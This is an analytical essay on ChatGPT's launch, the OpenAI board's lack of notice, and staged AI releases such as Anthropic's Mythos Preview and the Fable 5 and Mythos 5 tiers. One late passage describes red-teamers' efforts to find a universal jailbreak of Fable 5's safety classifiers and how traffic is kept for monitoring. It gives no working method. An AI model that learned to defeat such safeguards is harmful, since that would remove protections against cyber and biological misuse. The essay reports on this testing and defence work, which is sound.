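Talk to Transformer had a very simple interface, a box that completed whatever the visitor typed. People enjoyed it for a few minutes but had little use for it after that. AI Dungeon, a game in which the player typed an action and the model continued the story, did better. By early 2021 its maker was reporting 1.5 million players a month. GPT-3 therefore had a mass audience almost two years before ChatGPT, which shows that a playful interface could make an older model popular. It also suggests a limit, because the free invention that suits a fantasy game makes a model unsuitable for questions that need correct answers, such as those about tax.

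BlenderBot 3 is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the interface explains ChatGPT's success. Four months before ChatGPT, Meta put a chatbot with as many parameters as GPT-3 on a free web page. Meta had tuned it on conversations and let it search the internet, and it got plenty of press coverage. Reporters soon got it to insult Mark Zuckerberg and repeat false claims about the 2020 election, and the public lost interest. The Washington Post reported a different explanation from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said people found the bot boring because Meta had made it safe. Meta limited it to the United States, but that is a large enough country for a chatbot to become very popular. On either explanation, the problem was what the bot said, since its interface was much like ChatGPT's.

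Galactica failed even faster, and Meta closed the demonstration after three days. Meta had presented it as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles, but scientists found that it made up papers and facts. ChatGPT opened two weeks later and also made things up, but people received it much more warmly. OpenAI had promised less by calling ChatGPT a research preview and listing its faults, and users could ask it for poems and code as well as facts. They could also point out an error and continue the conversation, which they couldn't do with a false encyclopedia article.

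Character.AI, whose founders had worked on Google's unreleased chatbot LaMDA, let people talk to invented or imitated characters. Like ChatGPT, it put a conversational model on a free web page, and it opened ten weeks earlier, in the same autumn. It won devoted users who spent a great deal of time on it, but in those ten weeks teachers and chief executives did not feel they had to try it. It offered companionship and entertainment, while OpenAI offered help with nearly anything.

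The chat window depended on a good general model, which had itself depended on something like the chat window, so there is no single answer to how much each one explains. Suppose a weak chatbot on a free page attracts 1 million people, a strong model behind an API attracts 100,000, and the strong model on the free page attracts 100 million. Moving the strong model to the free page adds 99.9 million users, and replacing the weak chatbot with the strong model adds 99 million, so either change could be credited with nearly all the users.

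A company that already offers the strong model through an API only needs to know what will happen if it adds a chat page, without separating the model's effect from the interface's. In this example, its audience will grow a thousandfold. BlenderBot 3 shows that the growth may not come, but a company with a better model can't rely on the same outcome.

### DeepSeek's two releases

The Chinese company DeepSeek later provided something like a second test. On 26 December 2024 it published the weights of a model called V3, with a report that put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The release impressed specialists, but most other people didn't notice it. In January 2025 DeepSeek launched a phone app and then, on 20 January, released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before answering. People could download R1, use it through an API or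 talk to it free in the app. A week later the app was at the top of Apple's American chart for free apps. The same day, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

The sequence looks familiar. Experts had access to a strong model for a month before a popular product drew wider attention to it. The cost estimate that alarmed investors had been public since December. This is some evidence that a consumer app can spread information about a model when a technical report does not, even among investors with billions of dollars at stake.

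The response to DeepSeek's R1 doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because R1 was also a better model than V3, and DeepSeek claimed that it rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. The app also showed users R1's reasoning as it worked, which OpenAI's product did not do in full. Politics also played a part, because Americans had assumed that export controls on chips would hold Chinese companies back. V3 had already been available on the same free DeepSeek chat page without causing a stir outside the field, so in this case the change of model may have mattered more than the interface.

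Investors may also have needed time to read and argue about the December report, and might have reached the same view in February without any app. A one-day fall in share prices shows when a view became common, but is weak evidence of why investors came to hold it.

### How competitors reacted

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had moved teams onto new AI products. Pichai later told the Times podcast Hard Fork that he had not issued a code red himself, though he did not deny the urgency. In January 2023 the Times reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had joined meetings about the response and that the company planned to show more than 20 new products that year.

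Google had kept its own conversational models from general release. On 6 February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard, and the next day Microsoft presented a chat mode for its search engine Bing, built on a newer OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

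Google had invented much of the technology behind language models and knew what they could do, and OpenAI had been selling access to its API for two and a half years before ChatGPT opened. ChatGPT gave Google's managers evidence of demand and raised the prospect that people might ask a chatbot instead of searching.

Some of the rush began before ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was in advanced talks to put more money into OpenAI, and those talks led to the deal the companies announced in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. According to a New York Times account from February 2023, OpenAI's executives decided in mid-November to release a chatbot on an older model instead of waiting for GPT-4, partly because they worried that a rival would release one first.

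### Whether ChatGPT sped up AI

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In January 2023, after leaving the company, he published an essay called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people who worried about AI had accused researchers like him of hastening dangerous models by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF had not made much difference to profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

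In the discussion under the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, guessed that ChatGPT's launch had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. Christiano thought the launch had such an effect because most people had badly underestimated language models. He argued that they would have realized this sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 was released if ChatGPT had not already shown them. He accepted that a person could reasonably think the decision to launch was harmful, but he objected to assuming that none of the investment that followed would have happened without it.

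Christiano also thought the most important causes were that OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly to users and had made it easy for them to access. He expected that a version trained only on good sample conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have done about as well. If he was right, the interface and the conversational training mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning.

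Habryka's and Christiano's positions are closer than they look. Suppose ChatGPT convinced companies to spend an extra $3 billion a month on AI, three and a half months before GPT-4 would have. The launch would then have added about $10 billion, which is Habryka's figure, but after GPT-4's release monthly spending would have been the same without ChatGPT. Christiano could accept that figure and still say that the launch moved events forward by a few months at most.

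The two views differ on whether the effects of an early start fade. If a race makes managers permanently more willing to spend or to skip precautions, its effects grow with time, and a head start of a few months is the wrong measure of them. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, when analysts had predicted about $7 billion, which shows how quickly money moved. But GPT-4 had been out for two months by then, so the forecast fits either view.

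The evidence favors Christiano's view that a popular chatbot was coming anyway. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, Microsoft was negotiating its investment before the launch, Character.AI was open, and OpenAI's executives expected a rival to move soon. It is less certain that GPT-4 would have had the same effect by March. OpenAI released it to the public through ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 mainly to developers, as it had done with every earlier strong model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot would still have given the public access, though Microsoft might have released it later without ChatGPT's example.

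Christiano had another reason not to regret the timing. He argued that if people keep underestimating AI, investment is slower now but arrives more suddenly later, when the systems are stronger and there is less time to prepare. This argument for showing the public what models can do is strongest if governments and companies use the extra time well. It also implies that OpenAI had been making the eventual surprise larger since 2020 by keeping capable models where few people would encounter them.

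## Should OpenAI's board have been told about ChatGPT?

Some of OpenAI's directors did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch, and its popularity surprised the company's staff. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit so that profit would not drive its decisions, as the journalist Josh Tyrangiel explains in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Future Under Sam Altman — And Donald Trump* (2025). It later created a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Helen Toner, who joined that board in 2021, said its purpose was "making sure that the company's public good mission was primary", in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. Altman said in 2024 that most boards answer to shareholders, while a nonprofit's board has "quite a lot of power" and doesn't really answer to anyone (Lex Fridman Podcast's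 *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Directors can use that power well only if they know what the company is doing.

### The statements of 2024

Toner made her complaint public on 28 May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes it as part of her first long account of the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which OpenAI reversed within days. She gave the ChatGPT launch as one of four examples of Altman withholding information from directors or misleading them. She also said he had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, had given them inaccurate information about safety processes, and had lied to other directors to get her off the board. She said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, but after years of this the four directors who fired him no longer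 believed what he told them.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's return, replied in The Economist. They called ChatGPT a research project meant to show how useful OpenAI's models were in conversation, and said it was built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. They also defended Altman as "highly forthcoming" (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors*, 2024).

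Neither man was on the board in 2022, so neither could say from memory what it had heard then. They relied partly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee they chaired had overseen. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" and resulted from a loss of trust. That finding concerns the reasons for the 2023 dismissal and doesn't address whether the directors should have been told about ChatGPT a year earlier.

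Altman did not dispute the central fact. In an interview quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, he said that OpenAI had considered ChatGPT a low-key research release and had not expected what happened. He added that the company had talked a lot with the board about "a release plan that we were moving towards". He probably meant the plan for GPT-4, since he then said that OpenAI had finished training that model and was working out how to release it gradually. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and revived it only in November, so earlier talks with the board probably did not cover a November launch on GPT-3.5.

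### What Toner and Zilis said under oath

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competing AI company. In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of taking $38 million in donations from him and then betraying the nonprofit's mission. What the directors knew about ChatGPT was a side issue in the case, but it helped Musk's lawyers argue that OpenAI had hidden important decisions from its board.

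On 6 May 2026, jurors in Oakland, California, watched a video of Toner's deposition. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge that she said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

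Reporters heard some of the details differently. Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that Toner first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts could be true if the employee's question and the screenshots reached her at about the same time. Neither account has management telling her. If the employee did ask, they presumably thought the directors ought to know. Local News Matters links GPT-4 to her remark that she was used to the board not being informed, but Robertson and her colleagues link the remark to ChatGPT, and so does Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

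Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified in person the same day. According to The Verge, she said the "entire board" had been extremely concerned that OpenAI launched something so big "without any semblance of board communication". Business Insider's account is milder, saying only that the directors raised concern. Zilis said this was the first time she had raised a concern about Altman inside the company.

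"The entire board" can't be literally right, because Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were also directors and presumably knew about the launch. Zilis must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI. Their ignorance still matters most, because outside directors are there to check on the executives, and the executives' own knowledge of the launch does not count as informing the board.

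Zilis had several reasons to favour Musk. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she has four children with him, had worked for his companies Tesla and Neuralink, and had been a party to the lawsuit until she dropped her claims. Musk's lawyers represented her. Her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition, and when she recalled messages she had earlier forgotten, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told her, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." Eddy also pointed out that Zilis had voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk was attacking.

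Toner has a different stake, because her vote to dismiss Altman looks wiser if he really was keeping things from the board. She lost her seat when he came back. She had also clashed with him over a paper she co-wrote, which described the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival, more favorably than OpenAI's. But she had told the same story two years before the trial, and Altman's reply at the time was consistent with it.

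It is therefore well established that the outside directors got no advance notice. The claim that they all complained afterwards rests mainly on the memory of Zilis, who is close to Musk, so board minutes or emails from that winter would be better evidence.

When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer suggested to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported him saying of the old board, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings." Neither remark explains why the directors heard nothing about ChatGPT, and his most specific answer is still the 2024 interview. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed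 Musk's claims. The trial was about Musk's donations and the nonprofit's mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman should have told his directors in November 2022.

### The argument from an old model

Altman, Taylor and Summers all stressed how long GPT-3.5 had been available. None of them set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. The board needs notice only of significant releases.
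2. A release is significant only if the model is new.
3. ChatGPT's model was not new.
4. Therefore the board did not need notice of ChatGPT.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The first premise is close to right. In 2022 OpenAI released several text models and twice loosened its rules for developers, and directors who got a memo about every change would soon stop reading the memos. But notifying the board can take just a two-line email, while asking for its approval takes papers, a meeting and perhaps a delay. A board might reasonably want to approve very few releases but be told about more.

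The premise also leaves open who decides what counts as significant. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* argues that Altman's silence was clearly misconduct only if it broke a rule or expectation the board had set, and nobody has made such a rule public. That is a fair standard for blaming Altman, and it puts some of the responsibility on the directors. Toner was used to not being informed, so she had a reason to propose a written rule before ChatGPT was released. But the lack of a rule doesn't show that the board had no need to know, since it may have failed to write a rule it needed.

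The second premise is the weakest. Whether a model is new matters mostly for capability, which is only one of the five senses in which a release can be significant. ChatGPT greatly extended the model's reach by letting the general public talk to it on a free web page. It also carried risks that OpenAI had taken seriously when outside developers wanted to build similar products, since the company had told them it would rarely or never approve a chatbot that could talk about any subject. A director concerned with safety might well have asked what had changed. OpenAI's executives were hurrying partly because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and a board charged with putting the public good ahead of profit has an interest in such races. The defence is strongest on the fifth sense, because no known law, contract or company policy required Altman to tell the board.

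An email from Altman also counts against the second premise. On 1 October 2022 he wrote to the board that OpenAI would like to create and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. The email, which Willison quotes, came out in Musk's lawsuit. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so the planned model would have offered little new capability, but unlike GPT-3, people could have downloaded it. Altman wanted to release it before Stability AI or someone else released a similar one, and he thought the release would discourage others from publishing such models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. So two months before ChatGPT, he told the directors about a plan that mattered because of access and competition.

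His defenders could answer that OpenAI can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, whereas it could have closed ChatGPT's page at any time. This important difference may be why one plan reached the board and the other did not. But it concerns how people get the model, and under the second premise, only the model's novelty matters.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "model" means. Developers already had a GPT-3.5 model, but the chat-tuned model behind ChatGPT was new. Taylor and Summers accurately said that OpenAI had built ChatGPT on an existing model, but the word has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means the base model, the third premise is true, but the second then implies that no amount of further training could make a release significant. If it means the tuned model, the second premise becomes more plausible and the third is false.

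Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, made a better argument from the same facts. He said ChatGPT was "a much more aligned" and safer version of a model that had been public since March, and he was confused about why the launch was such a big deal. If tuning makes a model safer, the tuned version may need less notice than the original did. This argument is persuasive about the risk of a single conversation but less persuasive about the total risk, which also depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for.

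The directors' complaints suggest that they cared about public access too. Two days before ChatGPT opened, OpenAI had given developers text-davinci-003, which was also newly tuned. Under a rule based on new models, OpenAI had about as much reason to tell the board about that release as about ChatGPT, but Toner and Zilis complained about ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI could have known beforehand

Altman's other defence was that nobody expected much from ChatGPT, and the evidence supports this. The Atlantic, citing one employee, reported that some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It also reported that many people at OpenAI who had not worked on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. According to Bloomberg, employees thought the chatbot wasn't ready and would fail. Brockman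 told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it."

ChatGPT had a million sign-ups in five days, at least ten times the highest bet. It would be unfair to judge Altman's silence by the 100 million monthly visitors, Google's alarm or the investment that followed, because he could not have told the board about any of that in November.

But he could have reported much more. OpenAI knew that the page would be free and open to anyone in the countries it served, that people already liked chatting with its models in the Playground, and that it had discouraged developers from building this kind of product. The top guess in the bet, 100,000 users in a week, also exceeded the tens of thousands of developers OpenAI had reported for GPT-3 in early 2021. The developer count had presumably grown by 2022, and most of the bettors must have guessed lower, but the top guess still implied a large new audience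 for a language model.

A bet also shows only what someone thinks is most likely, but a manager deciding whether to notify the board should consider less likely results too. Suppose her best guess is 50,000 users, but she sees a 5 percent chance of 10 million. That chance alone adds 500,000 to the expected number of users, ten times her best guess. She could sensibly bet on 50,000 and still warn the board.

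Altman seems to have come closest to seeing that possibility. On launch day he wrote on Twitter that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think". In the same thread he called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations and "very much a research release". He probably expected this kind of product to become important but did not expect much from this one. The first remark is therefore weak evidence that he foresaw ChatGPT's success, but better evidence that he saw the launch as a step towards something important, which a board might want to know.

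Altman also made the decision himself. He told Tyrangiel that he doesn't often declare that the company is going to do something, but that he did so with ChatGPT while his staff were doubtful. Having overruled his colleagues on the launch, he is unlikely to have forgotten about it by the next time he wrote to his directors. Still, he may have insisted because a demo was easy to try, and most of the doubts he overruled seem to have been about whether people would like it, rather than whether it was dangerous.

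Low expectations also soon stopped being an excuse. In the first days after the launch, Altman noticed that usage reached a higher peak each day and a higher low each night. After about a week, he told colleagues that they were failing to understand what they had. From then on, he didn't need to predict ChatGPT's success to know that the directors would want a briefing.

### Whether a short notice was due

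The best argument for OpenAI is that telling the board would probably not have changed the decision to launch. The people who knew the model best expected little from it, GPT-3.5 had been on sale for months, and testing had found no new kinds of bad behaviour. Companies also have managers so that directors don't have to review every product, and the board might have wasted time second-guessing a decision that the staff could judge better.

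Telling the board might have changed how OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A director could have asked what the company would do if ten times as many people used it as expected, how staff would find out about harm, or whether Google would respond with its own chatbot. The answers might have led to a cap on sign-ups or a plan for sudden growth, and neither would have been a large burden. Outsiders can also notice things that insiders have stopped seeing. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, later said of the models that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes".

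The best argument for telling the board is that managers' forecasts should not decide what directors hear. If managers report only the launches they expect to be important, the board will miss the ones they underestimate, where a second opinion would be most useful. A board worried about safety can avoid this by basing notice on a fact known in advance, such as whether a launch will open a model to the general public without an application for the first time, rather than on the expected number of users. This rule would probably produce only a few emails a year.

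This is the better argument because the company would have had to do so little. Altman should have sent the directors a short message before the launch. He did not need their approval, and his failure to write is weak evidence that he meant to hide anything, since the people around him expected so little of ChatGPT.

Toner's wider charge was that her four examples formed a pattern. Suppose a director thinks each one has an 80 percent chance of being innocent. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are innocent is about 41 percent, so the director can reasonably accept each explanation and still lose confidence in Altman. But the examples aren't really independent, since someone who already distrusts him will read each one less charitably. ChatGPT is also among the easiest of the four to excuse, and though it is the best documented, the public evidence for some of the others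 is thin.

### Two variations on the launch

Suppose OpenAI had launched the same chatbot on the same day, but only 10,000 people had ever used it. Toner would probably never have mentioned it on a podcast. But on 29 November that launch would have looked exactly like the real one, with the same model, the same open page and the same doubtful staff, so if the board was due notice of one, it was due notice of both. It relies on hindsight to say that notice was due only because ChatGPT became so popular, or that a flop would have shown no notice was needed. The number of users affects how much harm the silence did and how much people mind it.

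Suppose OpenAI had trained a much stronger model and shown it to only 50 developers, all under contract. The trial would add almost nothing to the technology's reach, and the company could end it in an afternoon. A safety-minded board would still want to know, because the model might be able to do dangerous things that no earlier model could, and because a wider release would probably follow. The defence of Altman is right that a new model can matter a great deal, but wrong that a release matters only if the model is new.

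| Release | Rule: the model is much more capable | Rule: managers expect a large audience | Rule: the public gets access for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as it happened | No notice | No notice, going by the staff bets | Notice |
| The same launch with 10,000 users | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| A much stronger model shown to 50 developers | Notice | No notice | No notice |

The rule based on expected audience does worst because it misses all three releases. Each of the other two rules misses a case that directors would want to hear about, so a board would need both. The directors heard nothing about the weaker model that OpenAI was about to open to everyone, though by Altman's account they did hear about the plan for GPT-4, a much stronger model that the public could not yet use.

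## Holding a model back and giving users different versions

OpenAI's executives hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Google and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, both had capable chatbots in 2022 but chose not to release them to the general public.

### Two chatbots the public could not use

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of its researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pushed for public access. Executives turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, and both men left to found Character.AI. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app with three set activities. In one, Google set the model to steer the conversation back to dogs, much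 as OpenAI told developers to limit their chatbots to a few topics.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, had told employees that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot gave people wrong answers. That reason concerns the company more than the model, and it mattered much less once Google had to respond to a competitor. Google's Bard chatbot ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

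Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. The company explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put more weight on competition as a reason. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to the summer of 2022 and reports that Amodei feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a podcast interview that NDTV covered in 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were, and that a release might have left too little time to build them safely.

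Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Claude had presumably improved in the meantime, so the gap must have shrunk because other companies had released better models. A release can therefore become less significant while the developer holds the model back, at least if significance means giving the public something it could not already get.

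### Delay as a costly signal

In October 2023, while Helen Toner was still on OpenAI's board, she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. A company that doesn't care about safety can still say that it does. A costly signal is a statement or action that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political support if it fails to keep its word.

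CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink costs into something like a testing facility. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing inspections of its data centres. It can also take on reducible costs, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret, which it may recover over time.

The paper classed Claude's delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue while it waited. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the passage, which credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause. Toner and her co-authors acknowledged that GPT-3.5 was already widely used, and supposed that this was why OpenAI had not published detailed safety tests with ChatGPT. They still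 thought the launch had pushed competitors to shorten their safety reviews. The launch also overshadowed GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Toner had therefore argued in print, seven months before her podcast interview, that a chatbot built on an old model could have serious new effects.

Toner and Altman clashed over this paper. Altman called his own approach to the dispute "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, according to a New Yorker report that The Decoder summarises.

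One objection to the paper's praise for Anthropic is that the delay changed little. ChatGPT opened about three months after the decision that Perrigo describes, and the race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", and he later said that the world had probably gained a few months. Even that assumes Claude would have been a hit in 2022. BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI opened to the public that summer and autumn without starting a race, though Claude may have been good enough to start one. A delay also helps only if someone uses the time, and few people outside these companies knew there was anything to prepare for.

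That secrecy also weakens the signalling argument. Rivals cannot respond to restraint they haven't heard about, and Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly until March 2023, when the race was under way. But Perrigo reports that many people in the AI safety community took the decision as evidence that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim. If that reputation helped Anthropic recruit staff and raise funds, it offset part of what the company gave up by delaying, and the delay was closer to a reducible cost than an instalment cost.

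Anthropic probably did lose a lot by waiting. Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars, and Amodei told Kamath, the podcast's host, that the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". These losses make it harder to dismiss the delay as publicity, although a company of about 50 people might have struggled to serve an audience as large as ChatGPT's even if it had attracted one. But a company that waits for somebody else to go first lets its least cautious competitor choose the date, and in 2022 waiting gained the world about three months.

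### Releasing a model to discourage rivals

In 2022, Amodei worried that a release would make rivals speed up. In October of that year, Altman emailed OpenAI's directors to propose a different kind of release, a free model on the level of GPT-3 for home computers, partly to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He told them that they would discuss open-source strategy further at their next meeting.

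Other messages from 2022 show that his colleagues had similar ideas but disagreed about how far to go. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worrying that the company was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI. Mira Murati saw a chance to set standards for a growing group of developers and to reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within a couple of weeks, no matter what it took, just because Stability was about to publish one.

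Amodei and Altman could both have been right, because they had different models in mind. A much better chatbot shows competitors a market they might win. Giving away a two-year-old model discourages them, because investors will wonder who would pay a start-up for something similar. But there is little evidence that Altman's plan would have worked. In July 2022 an international group of researchers had published BLOOM, a free model as large as GPT-3, and other developers kept building their own models, though BLOOM was far too big for most people to run at home. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025.

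The email also makes it harder to infer a company's motives from how open it is. OpenAI could have presented the planned model as a gift to developers, many of whom would have welcomed it, but one purpose of the plan was to keep competitors from raising money. Restricting a model can also be good for business.

### Mythos Preview and the public warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card but did not offer the model to the public. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

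This was a staged release by audience. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview on hosted systems, where it could still end a partner's access. It also stated a condition for wider release, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-2. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, though it would decide for itself when it had met that condition.

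Altman called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. He said that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people", as index.vn reported, and he accepted that there were several ways to justify that view. OpenAI had itself been running a restricted programme for cybersecurity users since February, and expanded it soon after the announcement.

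*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses game theory to study how a laboratory's safety warning affects its competitors. In the model, a laboratory finds proof that its system is dangerous and chooses whether to publish that proof. Publishing helps defenders, but it also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory is ahead, because advanced systems produce dangerous findings more often. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research.

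Suppose that speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory is ahead and 2 if it isn't. The effort subtracts 3, and expected losses from an accident, given the confirmed danger, subtract another 3. Speeding up therefore leaves the rival 4 better off if the laboratory is ahead and 4 worse off if it isn't, so the rival should speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is more likely than not to be ahead. The laboratories with the best leads have the most to lose from being chased, so they keep quiet more often. A warning is therefore weaker evidence of a lead than the dangerous finding itself would be, and under many conditions the rival speeds up after only some of the warnings.

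Ding also finds a case in which warnings improve safety overall. If a laboratory's only reason for publishing is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. This may not hold if the laboratory gets some other reward for publishing. Altman's accusation therefore matters even to someone who accepts every technical claim in the system card. If the warning also attracted customers, Anthropic's willingness to publish it is weaker evidence that publishing made the world safer.

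This does not show that the warning did harm. Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its plans in response. Anthropic also published Mythos Preview's benchmark results, so competitors didn't have to guess from the warning how good it was. The theoretical model also applies only if the rival has a chance to catch up. If the lead looks unbeatable, news of it discourages rivals, which is closer to what Altman had hoped for in 2022.

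When Anthropic delayed releasing Claude in 2022, it kept quiet about the model, so rivals learned little from it but also had no example of restraint to follow. Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview while delaying its release, which gave other companies that example but also showed them how far ahead Anthropic was.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Anthropic said the two were the same underlying model with different safeguards. This arrangement is called tiered access.

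| Version | Users | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Lifted | On |
| Biology programme, planned for the following weeks | A small number of life scientists | On | Lifted |

Fable 5 runs with filters that Anthropic calls classifiers. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens if someone appears to be collecting Fable 5's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic reported from early data that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

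That average covers large differences between users. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may never see the older model, but a biologist will see it often, because Anthropic set Fable 5 to fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry. The figure also doesn't show how many flagged requests were dangerous. If 4 percent of sessions fall back and one session in 1,000 is malicious, at least 39 out of 40 fallbacks affect someone who meant no harm. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

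Anthropic had reason to be cautious, since in one test the model wrote an attack on a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, though nobody was trying to get around the safeguards in those tests. In a separate bug bounty programme, outsiders did try, and after more than 1,000 hours they had not found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on all kinds of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing such methods entirely is probably impossible, and wants to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, including from business customers.

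In June, the public got a newer model of the same class as the one Anthropic had held back in April, with new safeguards. Mythos 5 had replaced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described it as comparable or somewhat stronger. Axios is therefore slightly off in describing the June launch as a public version of the model Anthropic had thought too disruptive to release in April. The arrangement of public and restricted versions lasted, apart from an interruption that the US government ordered. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Fable 5.1, released in September, and notes that a restricted model called Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model.

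### Whether the same model can be a new release

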